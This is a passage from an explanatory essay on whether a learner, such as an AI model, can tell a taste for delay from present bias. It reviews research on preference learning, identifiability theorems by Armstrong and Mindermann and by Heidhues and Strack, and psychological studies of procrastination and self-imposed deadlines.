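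Horter and colleagues tried to correct for this by changing α, the parameter for how reliably people pick the better option, from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability b that the response a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − b))),

where t is a threshold and k determines how sharply α falls around it. In their larger experiment, t was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with b at 0.2 therefore had almost full weight, and one with b at 0.6 had almost none. The judge looks at the chosen response and not just the question, so the method keeps the answers of people who avoided the trap.

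They used two sets of questions. The smaller has 205 questions on eight biases: anchoring, the base rate fallacy, the conjunction fallacy (as in the Linda problem), the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence, the regression fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. The researchers simulated human feedback by pairing a biased answer with an unbiased one for each question and labelling the biased answer as preferred most of the time.

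Before training, Mistral 7B, a small language model, gave the unbiased answer on the larger set 42.4% of the time. The table shows how often it did so after training.

| Biased labels for every unbiased one | α fixed at 1 | α set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Lowering α for every comparison did not help, because it weakened the good and bad labels equally and the bad ones still outnumbered the good ones. On the smaller set, with three biased labels for every unbiased one, adjusting α gave 49.2% unbiased answers, compared with 9% to 10% with a fixed α. The model also did 8.3 percentage points better than before training, but with only 21 test questions this difference was not statistically significant.

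The method depends heavily on the judge. On the larger set, for the 21 biases that the judge could spot more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed α. For the four biases where the judge was close to guessing, it was at most one point higher. When most of the labels are wrong, the judge supplies the right answer by deciding which labels to ignore.

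This is reasonable for Linda, because anyone can check the logic. It's harder to justify for the student who says she would rather write tomorrow. The smaller set of eight biases doesn't include present bias, and a judge that discounted her answer would have to assume that waiting was a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. They respond that they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally.

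### Choosing what to ask

People soon tire of questions, so a learner should ask the most informative ones. A question is useless if every plausible reward function predicts the same answer. Suppose the assistant asks the student whether she would rather write on day 1 with 3 units of effort or on day 4 with 30. She would probably choose day 1 even if finishing on day 4 were worth an extra 15 units to her. If writing on day 4 took 13 units instead, that preference would predict that she chooses day 4, while procrastination would predict day 1.

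Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, designed a way for a robot to work out which of a person's preferences its demonstrations had failed to convey. Suppose someone guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. In their model, the effect of each feature on her behaviour depends on

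attention × importance × amount of the feature.

If her attention to the laptop is zero, its importance could be anything and her behaviour would look the same.

The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator either pursued that feature or ignored it. A language model removes features unlikely to matter. The robot then says what it is unsure of, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. It uses the new demonstrations mainly to learn about the feature it named, and the old ones for everything else.

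Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. After the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by about 2% of the range between the worst and best movements. When it gave no guidance, or only showed them what it had learned so far, new demonstrations made the reward slightly worse. But most of the advantage came from a special weighting of the demonstrations. Naming the feature didn't help without that weighting, and when all three conditions used it, the differences between them were not statistically significant. Five participants preferred being told what the robot was unsure of, and five preferred seeing it move.

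Asking for more demonstrations also makes more work for someone who has already struggled to show what she wants. In a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant ones have little or no weight. It then asks the person to compare the two movements it expects will most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In simulations, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by 13% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case.

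They also tested it with 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task. Better starting assumptions and telling people which feature to focus on both improved what the robot learned, and the two worked best together. Participants also found the questions easier when they knew what to focus on. But the researchers told the robot which feature it was missing, so they didn't test whether it could work this out. In the simulations, focusing on a single neglected feature helped at first but became a disadvantage after more questions, because the robot couldn't learn from the answers how to trade that feature off against the others.

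Both methods would probably fail to ask the student about her late essays. They treat variation as a sign of inattention and consistency as a sign of purpose. She finishes on day 4 every time, so they would treat the timing as something she had already made clear. They would be more likely to ask about things that vary between essays, such as whether she works at home or in the library.

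## Can behaviour alone separate a taste for delay from a failure of will?

A learner wouldn't need to ask the student about her late essays if it could work out the reason by watching her long enough. Researchers have proved several results about when that is possible, and most are discouraging.

### Any behaviour fits any wish

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the learner far more than a real one would ever have. It knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It only has to split her policy π into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is their name for the model of the person. A pair fits if

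p(R) = π.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and return the policy regardless. So unless the learner assumes something about the planner, a person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

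The library reader who always moved to the quiet room was a milder case of ambiguity, because if she is known to choose perfectly, a learner can narrow down her preferences by observing her in more buildings. Those extra observations don't help when nothing is known about how she chooses.

Three very simple pairs fit any behaviour. The first three rows of the table apply them to the student, who waits on days 1 to 3 and writes on day 4. The fourth row is the explanation from present bias, and the fifth is its mirror image.

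| What she wants | How she chooses | When she should write, if this is true |
|---|---|---|
| A point for each thing she actually does | Always takes the action with the most points | Day 4 |
| To avoid a penalty point for each thing she actually does | Always takes the action with the most penalty points | Day 1 |
| Nothing | Does the same whatever she wants | Any day |
| As little effort as possible | Plans like an unaware procrastinator | Day 1 |
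| As much effort as possible | Reverses her wishes, then plans like an unaware procrastinator | Day 4, and the essay should be harder |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour, but what an assistant should do depends on which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that no choice is safe, because whatever the assistant does, some reward function would make it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

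### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Most of these explanations are silly, and scientists usually deal with silly explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument that this doesn't help goes as follows:

1. Take any pair that fits, however sensible. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the person's policy, so a program for the pair needs only a small addition to produce the policy.
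2. A few more lines turn the policy into one of the silly pairs, for example "give a point for whatever the policy does".
3. So each silly pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

The mirror image is even easier to construct, since it only requires negating both the reward function and the planner.

This proves that the silly pairs are close to the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the true pair. The difference could matter because if a learner halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones.

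Three arguments support the conjecture. First, a sensible pair has to include the exact size of every bias in every situation, which the silly pairs leave out. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about which choices are mistakes, so a sensible pair also has to include somebody's standards. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

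These arguments are suggestive at best. Human biases help to produce human behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour might have to describe the biases anyway. In that case, a sensible pair could be among the simplest. But its mirror image would differ from it by only two minus signs, and an assistant that relied on the mirror image would try to make the student's essays as hard as possible.

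It matters which version of the reward function an assistant has, because the assistant acts on the reward function itself. The same trick would do no harm in a scientific theory. If a physicist put two minus signs into her equations so that they cancelled out, both versions would make the same predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction between attributing goals to people to predict them and working out their preferences to satisfy them. A simple explanation might be ideal for predicting people but useless for helping them.

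Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves implausible pairs of planner and reward function among the simplest. Requiring a simple reward function favours the interpretation that the student wants nothing, and requiring a simple planner favours the interpretation that the student always chooses the action with the highest reward.

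### How much a learner has to assume

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. He considered even this problem unsolved.

Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. But Christiano argues that an assistant relying on a perfectly accurate model of the student, which predicts that she will write on day 4, could only copy her. To do better than she does, the assistant has to separate the parts of her behaviour it should keep from the parts it should throw out. It does this using a model of her mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". More accurate predictions can't show whether the error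 model is right, since all five explanations in the table predict her behaviour equally well.

Christiano also doubted that anyone could write the error model by hand, because he thought describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would probably be no easier than describing human behaviour completely. There may not be a good answer to what a perfect version of a person would do. The best principled answer to what the human brain optimises may be reproductive success, which isn't what the student wants help with.

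He accepted that the approach works in narrow domains such as driving, where people are close to rational and a simple error model is roughly right, but he doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company. The decision about the essay is much smaller than either, but the usual error model is still wrong for it.

One objection is that people often agree about what their friends want and when those friends are letting themselves down. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to people too, so we must share some assumptions that we didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and suggest that a learner with a few of them might be able to work out the rest from data.

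Even modest assumptions can help a lot. Suppose the learner assumes that, other things being equal, people prefer to spend less effort on the same essay. Then present bias is the only explanation left in the table. Shah and colleagues' learner also worked with modest assumptions, such as that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people plan a bit, act, and then plan again. Their program can infer what someone was trying to do even when she fails.

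The theorem shows that a learner has to assume something, but not that it has to assume much. But assuming that the student dislikes effort isn't enough to tell whether she is procrastinating. She could dislike effort and also get an extra 15 units from finishing on day 4, or she could be waiting for an easier day. Economists have studied how much a learner can find out about present bias under much stronger assumptions.

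### Two people with a parking fine

Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who has to complete a task by a deadline. The analyst already knows that she discounts the future by δ and β, as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. The effort required is drawn from the same distribution every day. The analyst doesn't see the effort, but knows exactly how likely she is to complete the task on each day if she hasn't done so already. Heidhues and Strack ask whether the analyst can infer β from these probabilities.

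The assumption that every day has the same distribution of difficulty helps the analyst. Without it, she could trivially explain any pattern of completion by supposing that easy days are common whenever the person tends to finish.

In their first example, two people each receive a parking fine with 30 days to pay. Failing to pay costs 5 units, and δ is 1. One person is time-consistent, and on a typical day paying would cost her about 2.7 units of hassle. The other is an aware procrastinator with a β of 0.8. His typical cost is about 1.6 units, but it varies more from day to day. On each of the 30 days, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point. If the fine is still unpaid on the last day, each has about a 73% chance of paying it.

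A rush at the deadline is poor evidence of present bias. The person with present bias and the person without it both become less picky about when to pay as the days run out. Present bias gives the first person an extra reason to wait, but his lower costs offset this. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider independently found the same problem in a simple model based on how people in New York City respond to parking tickets.

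Suppose two students have three days to write an essay, and must write it on day 3 if they haven't already. One is time-consistent and the other has a β of one half. Every morning, each student learns how much effort the essay would take that day.

| | Time-consistent student | Present-biased student |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on an easy day (1 in 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Effort on a middling day (1 in 4) | 6 | 3 |
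| Effort on a hard day (1 in 2) | 10 | 12 |
| Average effort | 7 | 7 |
| How waiting feels on day 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| How waiting feels on day 1 | 5.5 | 2.25 |

On day 2, waiting means writing on day 3 with an average effort of 7. The time-consistent student therefore writes if day 2 is easy or middling. On day 1, waiting means an average effort of ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 6 + ½ × 7 = 5.5, so she writes only if day 1 is easy.

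The present-biased student weighs any future effort at half its size. On day 2, waiting feels like an effort of 3.5, so she also writes if the day is easy or middling. On day 1, waiting means an average effort of ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 4.5, which feels like 2.25, so she also writes only if the day is easy. Her choices are the same whether or not she foresees her bias.

Both students therefore write on day 1 a quarter of the time. If they don't, they write on day 2 half the time, and otherwise on day 3. But if an assistant reminded them to write on a middling first day, the present-biased student would save 1.5 units of effort on average, while the time-consistent student would lose half a unit.

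### Every present bias fits

Heidhues and Strack prove that this always happens. Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T be the probabilities of completing the task on each day if it is still undone, and suppose that

0 < p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_T < 1.

Then for any β and δ, some distribution of effort would make a person with those values behave in exactly this way. This holds whether people fully foresee their bias or don't foresee it at all, although in the second case the proof requires δ to be below 1 and a penalty for not finishing. They also prove that in this kind of problem the probabilities never fall as the deadline approaches. So if the data fit the model at all, they fit it with every degree of present bias, including none.

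The proof works much like the essay example. Each day has a cut-off, and the person completes the task if the effort is below it. If β changes, the cut-offs move. For an aware person, Heidhues and Strack place the possible levels of effort at the cut-offs and choose how often each level occurs, so that she completes the task exactly as often as in the data. They find these frequencies by solving a set of linear equations, which always has a solution. The argument for unaware people is more elaborate, because changing the distribution of effort also changes what they wrongly expect of themselves.

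Knowing the average effort and how much it varies doesn't let the analyst separate the two either. If the penalty for not finishing is unknown, a perfectly patient and time-consistent person can produce any such pattern of completion, whatever the average effort and its variation.

Heidhues and Strack stress that present bias may still be a major reason for last-minute work, and the theorem doesn't show that people who finish at the last minute are usually being sensible. The theorem depends on the effort being hidden. In the original essay example, the learner was given the effort for each day, so waiting for an easier day couldn't explain the delay. But the learner still couldn't distinguish present bias from a liking for lateness, a preference that Heidhues and Strack's model leaves out.

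### Guessing the distribution

Economists often assume the shape of the distribution and then estimate β. Heidhues and Strack's second example shows how wrong the estimate can be. A time-consistent person has five periods to complete a task. Her payoff from doing it is drawn from a uniform distribution with a mean of 0, so every payoff within a range is equally likely, and on some days she enjoys the task. The analyst knows the mean, the amount of variation, δ and the exact probabilities of completion, and gets only the shape wrong.

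| Shape the analyst assumes | Estimated β, assuming she is aware | Estimated β, assuming she is unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The analyst would have little reason to suspect a mistake. If the time-consistent person hasn't yet completed the task, her probabilities of doing so in each of the first four periods are 25.8%, 30.5%, 37.5% and 50%. For an unaware procrastinator with a β of 0.82 and normally distributed payoffs, the probabilities would be 25.9%, 30.3%, 37.2% and 50%. Even with records from 100,000 people, the evidence would typically favour the correct explanation by less than ten to one.

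Longer records don't solve the problem. Even with 30 or 60 periods, assuming the wrong shapes still led to estimates of β well below 1. In another version, the person really was an unaware procrastinator with a β of 0.9, and the estimates eventually moved further from 0.9 as the number of periods grew.

### What she would pay to be rid of it

Heidhues and Strack then suppose that the analyst also learns, at the end of each period, how much the person would pay to be rid of the task. For a tax return, this is what she would pay to have somebody else file it immediately with no hassle.

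A person who puts off an unpleasant task in the hope of an easier day loses that hope quickly as the deadline approaches, because fewer days remain. A present-biased person is willing to put the task off even with little hope of an easier day, so the amount she would pay to delay it changes more slowly. This difference helps to tell the two apart.

Suppose the present-biased student in the three-day example values a unit of money as much as a unit of effort. She would pay 2.25 to be rid of the essay at the end of day 1, and 3.5 at the end of day 2. For a time-consistent student with δ = 1 to name the same prices, the essay would have to take her an average of 1 unit of effort on the occasions when she writes it on day 2. But on half of those occasions, it takes an amount of effort that would have made her put it off on day 1, which must be more than 2.25 units. On the other half, the effort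 would have to average less than zero, so she would have to enjoy writing the essay. An analyst who is sure that nobody enjoys writing it can therefore conclude that the student is present-biased.

Pinning down β can take a lot of this data. In the example with uniform payoffs, five periods of prices leave any β between 0.82 and 1.28 possible, even if the analyst knows that δ is 1. (A β above 1 means giving extra weight to the future.) Twenty periods pin β down tightly if the analyst knows δ, but if she doesn't, even a β of 0.84 remains possible. These figures also assume that the person foresees her own bias and that each extra pound is worth the same to her. Twenty periods of prices would also be hard to collect, because few students would put up with twenty offers to buy them out of one essay.

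### The gym membership

Heidhues and Strack's analyst tries to find out how a person discounts the future. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) assume that the learner already knows this and tries to find the person's reward function.

Their example is a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership is worth −1 to her, exercising is worth −16 and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. Going home is worth 0. These happen one step apart, and she gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Before buying, the whole plan is worth

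−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which is better than going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

so she would rather go home.

If she doesn't foresee this reversal, she buys the membership and never uses it. If she does foresee it, she doesn't buy one, because she knows she wouldn't go. Skalse and Abate also consider a *resolute* person, who sticks to her original plan whatever she feels like later, so she buys the membership and exercises.

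Suppose a learner observes the unaware woman's behaviour and is given both her exact discounting and the fact that she is unaware. It still can't distinguish her from someone with quite different tastes.

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Woman who likes joining gyms | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The woman who likes joining gyms enjoys buying the membership but doesn't intend to use it. Buying is worth 1 overall to both her and the woman who wants to be fit. Once they have bought the membership, exercising is worth −1 to both. So they behave identically, and under the Boltzmann formula they also make random slips equally often.

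But an assistant should treat them differently. If every reward counts in full, the woman who wants to be fit gains 13 units by buying the membership and exercising. The other woman does best to buy the membership and go home, and would lose 1 unit if the assistant talked her into exercising. An aware woman who wants to be fit is no easier to interpret, because she never joins and so looks like someone who sees no benefit in exercise.

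This happens because behaviour in a given situation reveals only how much better one action is than another. The woman gives the next step half the weight of the current one. The learner could subtract 2 units from the value of what happens next and add 1 unit to the value of what happens now, and she would still do the same thing. But for anyone who counts both steps in full, this lowers the total by 1 unit. Large enough changes of this kind alter which plan is best.

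Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any task that is sure to end after a limited number of steps. Suppose the learner uses the inferred reward with a different discount function, for example to work out what someone would do without present bias. If the two discount functions give the next step different weights, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the original discounting but a different policy under the new one. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the learner only has to predict what the person will do in the same task.

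However, the theorem doesn't account for how plausible the twin is. Few people join gyms for the pleasure of joining, so a learner that started with sensible probabilities would give that explanation little weight. The student's case would be harder to judge, because some people do like working at the last minute. The theorem also concerns behaviour in a single environment, and a learner could often do better by watching the person in others. For instance, it could offer the woman a free class tomorrow that she can't cancel. If she wants to be fit, the class looks worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to her today, so she accepts. If she just likes joining gyms, it looks worth −0.5 and she declines.

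### Evidence that breaks the tie

The offer of a class helps because it lets the woman choose before she has to make the effort. Present bias makes people more patient about choices further ahead. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, describes an experiment with thirsty people. When they could have juice immediately or twice as much in five minutes, 60% took the smaller amount. When the choice was between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30% did. Tastes do change from one moment to the next, but random changes would not consistently make people more patient about later choices.

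That experiment compared choices about different dates. An experimenter can also offer people the same choice again when the date is closer. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, found reversals in both kinds of experiment. As with the student asked both in the evening and in the morning, a taste for delay wouldn't explain these reversals.

Whether the choices involve money or work also matters. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found very little time inconsistency when people chose between payments, but considerably more present bias when they chose when to do work. A learner meant to work out why the student puts off her essays should therefore offer her choices about work, not money.

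A broken plan may only mean that something came up. Suppose a student plans on Monday to write on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. On four Tuesdays in ten, writing that day saves her 10 units of effort compared with waiting, and on the other six it takes 1 unit more. Writing on Tuesday saves her 3.4 units on average, so she is right to plan on it, but she is also right to change her mind 60% of the time. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that, for a common type of preference, changes of mind rule out time consistency only if people always reverse their earlier choice, which rarely happens in real data.

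They also show that time inconsistency can be detected if people can put a price on their options. If the student is time-consistent, she should value the option of writing on Tuesday at 3.4 units when asked on Monday. The values she gives on Tuesdays, some positive and some negative, should also average 3.4. If they average much less, bad luck can't be the whole explanation. Paying for an earlier deadline can also be evidence of present bias, although in Heidhues and Strack's model even a procrastinator who knows she is present-biased never wants one.

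The unaware student from the original example should be an easier case, because she plans to write on day 2 and never does. But the learner would have to know her plans, and the dates on her essays don't reveal them.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, everything a person would say or pay also counts as behaviour. Her answers and payments can therefore separate present bias from a taste for delay only if the learner already assumes something about how they relate to her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how she makes her decisions might provide a different kind of evidence.

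In their example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he will. She makes the same move in both cases, although her reward functions are exact opposites. We could tell which she wanted if we could see whether she was calculating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner.

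This works only if we know what each part of the process represents. In a computer program, a variable called "chance of winning" may mean what its name suggests, but nothing in Alice's brain has a label. Similarly, a learner would have to know which activity in the student's brain represented effort before it could see that she gave tomorrow's effort half the weight of today's, which would be good evidence of present bias.

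## Do people who procrastinate enjoy it, and who decides that it is a mistake?

If the dates on a student's essays don't show whether she likes finishing late, a learner has to rely partly on how common that preference is. In an earlier example, the learner started with an illustrative probability of 1 in 1,000. Psychologists have looked for people who enjoy delay, mostly with questionnaires.

### The thrill of the deadline

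Ferrari (1992), in *Psychometric Validation of Two Procrastination Inventories for Adults*, suggested that some people put tasks off because they enjoy the last-minute rush, and that the pleasure leads them to do it again. Psychologists call them *arousal procrastinators*. *Avoidant procrastinators* delay to protect their self-esteem, for example to avoid finding out how good they are at something. If the student were an arousal procrastinator, the naive learner would be right to infer that she prefers to put her work off.

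Ferrari gave several questionnaires to 215 students who also worked full-time and were 34 years old on average. Two measured procrastination. Scores on one, the General Procrastination Scale, rose slightly with sensation seeking. People who scored high on the other tended to have low self-esteem and to enjoy thinking less. The two procrastination scores were almost unrelated, so Ferrari concluded that they reflected different motives.

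This is weak evidence that arousal procrastinators exist. The correlation with sensation seeking was 0.23, so sensation seeking accounted for about 5% of the variation in procrastination scores. The examples Ferrari gives from the General Procrastination Scale are about returning phone calls promptly and buying essentials at the last minute, and don't mention excitement. The sensation-seeking questionnaire also measures how impulsive and easily bored people are. Either trait could make someone put off dull work without enjoying the deadline.

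In 2009, the psychologists Simpson and Pychyl tested whether people procrastinate for excitement, using a survey of 311 undergraduates. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. The questions about procrastination and those about sensation seeking fell into separate groups. Some students believed they procrastinated for the excitement, but sensation seeking, extraversion and a third measure of appetite for stimulation together explained only 5.2% of the variation in this belief.

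Steel tested the whole classification in *Arousal, avoidant and decisional procrastinators* (2010). He combined the results of earlier studies, analysed answers from over 4,000 people, and found no good support for separating arousal from avoidance. According to *Irrational Delay Revisited* (Svartdal and Steel, 2017), the questions most closely tied to problematic delay came from both of Ferrari's procrastination questionnaires and a third about indecision. Svartdal and Steel's own analysis, of 4,169 people, did find three groups of questions, but these were about deciding, acting and finishing late, not motives. They recruited participants through a website about procrastination, which people happy with the habit would have little reason to visit.

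Some researchers still count arousal among the adaptive parts of procrastination, as *Development and Validation of the Multidimensional Procrastination Scale in Chinese* does. However, people who score as arousal procrastinators don't seem especially pleased with the results of procrastinating. *Life Regrets by Avoidant and Arousal Procrastinators* compared groups drawn from 2,887 American adults. Both avoidant and arousal procrastinators reported more regret than non-procrastinators about their education, parenting, health, finances, and relations with family and friends.

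### Procrastinating on purpose

*Rethinking Procrastination* (Chu and Choi, 2005) proposed a different kind of contented procrastinator. An *active procrastinator* decides to delay, likes working under pressure and finishes on time. A *passive procrastinator* doesn't mean to delay but can't get started. Chu and Choi surveyed 230 undergraduates at three Canadian universities and divided them into three groups. Scores in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7, except for the grade average.

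| | Non-procrastinators | Passive procrastinators | Active procrastinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 77 | 74 | 79 |
| Procrastination | 3.12 | 5.16 | 5.26 |
| Sense of control over time | 4.95 | 3.60 | 4.22 |
| Stress | 3.87 | 4.79 | 3.87 |
| Depression | 2.84 | 3.29 | 2.67 |
| Grade point average | 3.39 | 3.09 | 3.26 |

The active procrastinators put things off as much as the passive ones, but were no more stressed than students who didn't procrastinate. However, this result is partly built into the questionnaire, because students counted as active only if they scored well on questions about things like whether they met their deadlines and whether putting work off helped them. People who say that delay works for them will tend to report less stress and better grades.

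Chu and Choi chose the cut-off to make the two groups about the same size, so the table also doesn't show that half of all procrastinators are active. The students reported everything themselves, on one occasion, so good grades may make people relaxed about delay, rather than the other way round. Such deliberate delay isn't procrastination by Steel's definition.

Even an active procrastinator may not value finishing late for its own sake. One of Chu and Choi's questions was whether students work better under pressure. If pressure helps the student concentrate, the essay may take her less effort on day 4. She would then be glad to have an assistant that helped her concentrate just as well on day 1.

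### Relief first, stress later

Tice and Baumeister followed students through a term in *Longitudinal Study of Procrastination, Performance, Stress, and Health* (1997). Early in the term, procrastinators reported less stress and illness than other students. Late in the term, they reported more of both, and they were sicker overall. They also got lower grades on all assignments.

So procrastinators did benefit from delay, but the benefit came while the deadline was far away. The naive learner infers that the student enjoyed the last-minute rush on day 4, but she actually enjoyed not having to work on days 1 to 3.

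The link with grades is fairly weak in other research. In Chu and Choi's survey, the correlation between procrastination and grades was −0.20. Ferrari correlated two procrastination scores with two exam results in each of two classes, which had 52 and 59 students. All eight correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26. None was statistically significant, possibly because the classes were so small.

In The Conversation's *Procrastination is linked to poor health*, researchers describe a larger study in which they followed 3,525 students from eight universities in and around Stockholm. They wanted to know whether procrastination leads to poor health or the reverse, which earlier studies mostly couldn't show. They found that procrastination was linked to worse health later on. Following people over time helps show which came first, but something else, such as a difficult home life, could still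 cause both.

Not everyone who delays feels bad about it. *Delaying Academic Tasks and Feeling Bad About It* reports that, among 1,441 people, questions about delay and questions about the distress it causes formed two separate groups. People who scored high on one group still tended to score high on the other.

People can also prefer delay without enjoying it. The psychiatrist Ainslie (2008), in *Procrastination*, describes an experiment in which rats could avoid a five-second electric shock by accepting a half-second shock a little earlier. They rarely accepted the short shock when it would come immediately, but accepted it between 50% and 95% of the time when it was 20 to 60 seconds away. Their refusals are not evidence that they liked the longer shock. Ainslie thinks that procrastination is the most basic impulse because it requires no thrill, only a temporary preference for less unpleasantness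 now.

### Deadlines people set for themselves

If people choose to set themselves early deadlines, that is evidence that they don't enjoy finishing late, because someone who enjoyed it would have no reason to give up the option.

Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, paid students at New York University to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words, which usually took less than an hour. In one version, students had a week to do one list for $20. In another, they had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Some could set themselves earlier deadlines at the start, but a student who missed one lost the payment for that list.

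A time-consistent student should never set such a deadline, since it only removes the chance to wait for a better moment. But 31% of the students with one list set a deadline. Among students with three lists, between 33% and 62% set one for the first list, depending on the session.

The deadlines didn't clearly help students finish. Among students with one list, 57% of those who could set a deadline completed the list, compared with 46% of those who couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The table shows the results with three lists.

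| Deadlines before the end of the two weeks | Lists completed |
|---|---|
| None | 47.0% |
| Set by the researchers, evenly spaced | 40.6% |
| Students could set their own | 36.8% |

The difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. Bisin and Hyndman think one reason was overconfidence. On average, students put their chances of finishing all three lists at 83% to 90%, but no more than 38% of any group finished them. Many made a mistake in a list and gave up. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92% never attempted the second. Students who started within a few hours of a deadline had less time to correct mistakes, and fewer than half of them finished.

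The students were often wrong about what would help them, but the experiment is still some evidence of what they wanted. Those who set deadlines risked losing money to make themselves finish earlier. They don't seem to have used the deadlines as reminders, because in a follow-up session, students who could also get email reminders were more likely to set deadlines.

The experiment provides less evidence about people who don't foresee their own delays. Bisin and Hyndman labelled students as present-biased if their survey answers resembled those of students who set deadlines, which 42% did. These students finished later than the others with one list, but not with three. But an unaware procrastinator sees no need for a deadline, so this labelling method would tend to count her as time-consistent.

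The best-known evidence that deadlines help comes from Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). Business students wrote papers in the first study, and people proofread texts in the second. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that participants did worst with no intermediate deadlines and better when they set their own, especially if they spaced them evenly.

These results now look doubtful. Bisin and Hyndman reanalysed the data from the first study and found a significant improvement only in final grades, not in the papers to which the deadlines applied. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated the second study with adult participants and did not get the original results. Its preprint, *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (2024), reports that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all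 three measures of performance. The replication undermines the claim that deadlines improve people's work, but not the finding that many people choose to set them.

### What refusing a deadline shows

Suppose that, on the evening before day 1, somebody offers the student a binding deadline at the end of day 1. The essay takes 3 units of effort on day 1, 5 on day 2, 8 on day 3 and 13 on day 4, and β is one half for both procrastinators.

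Without the deadline, the aware procrastinator expects to write on day 2, which feels like 2.5 units on the evening before day 1. With the deadline, she would write on day 1, which feels like 1.5 units. She would therefore give up as much as 1 unit that evening to have the deadline. The unaware procrastinator would give up nothing, because she believes she will write on day 1 even without the deadline. In fact, without it she will write on day 4 and lose 10 units.

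The table adds three students without present bias. One only wants to keep her effort down. Another gets an extra 15 units from finishing on day 4. The third finds out each morning whether the essay would take 2 or 10 units that day, with equal probability.

| Student | When she expects to write without the deadline | Value of the deadline to her |
|---|---|---|
| Aware procrastinator | Day 2 | 1 |
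| Unaware procrastinator | Day 1 | 0 |
| Wants to keep her effort down | Day 1 | 0 |
| Likes finishing late | Day 4 | −5 |
| Waits for an easy day | The first easy day, or day 4 | −3.5 |

Refusing to pay for the deadline therefore doesn't show that a student enjoys delay, because four of the five would refuse. Refusing a free deadline is some evidence that she does, because a student who likes finishing late would certainly refuse it, while the unaware procrastinator thinks it makes no difference. If the unaware procrastinator decides by tossing a coin, a refusal doubles the odds that the student likes lateness. A learner that started with odds of 1 to 100 would move to 1 to 50.

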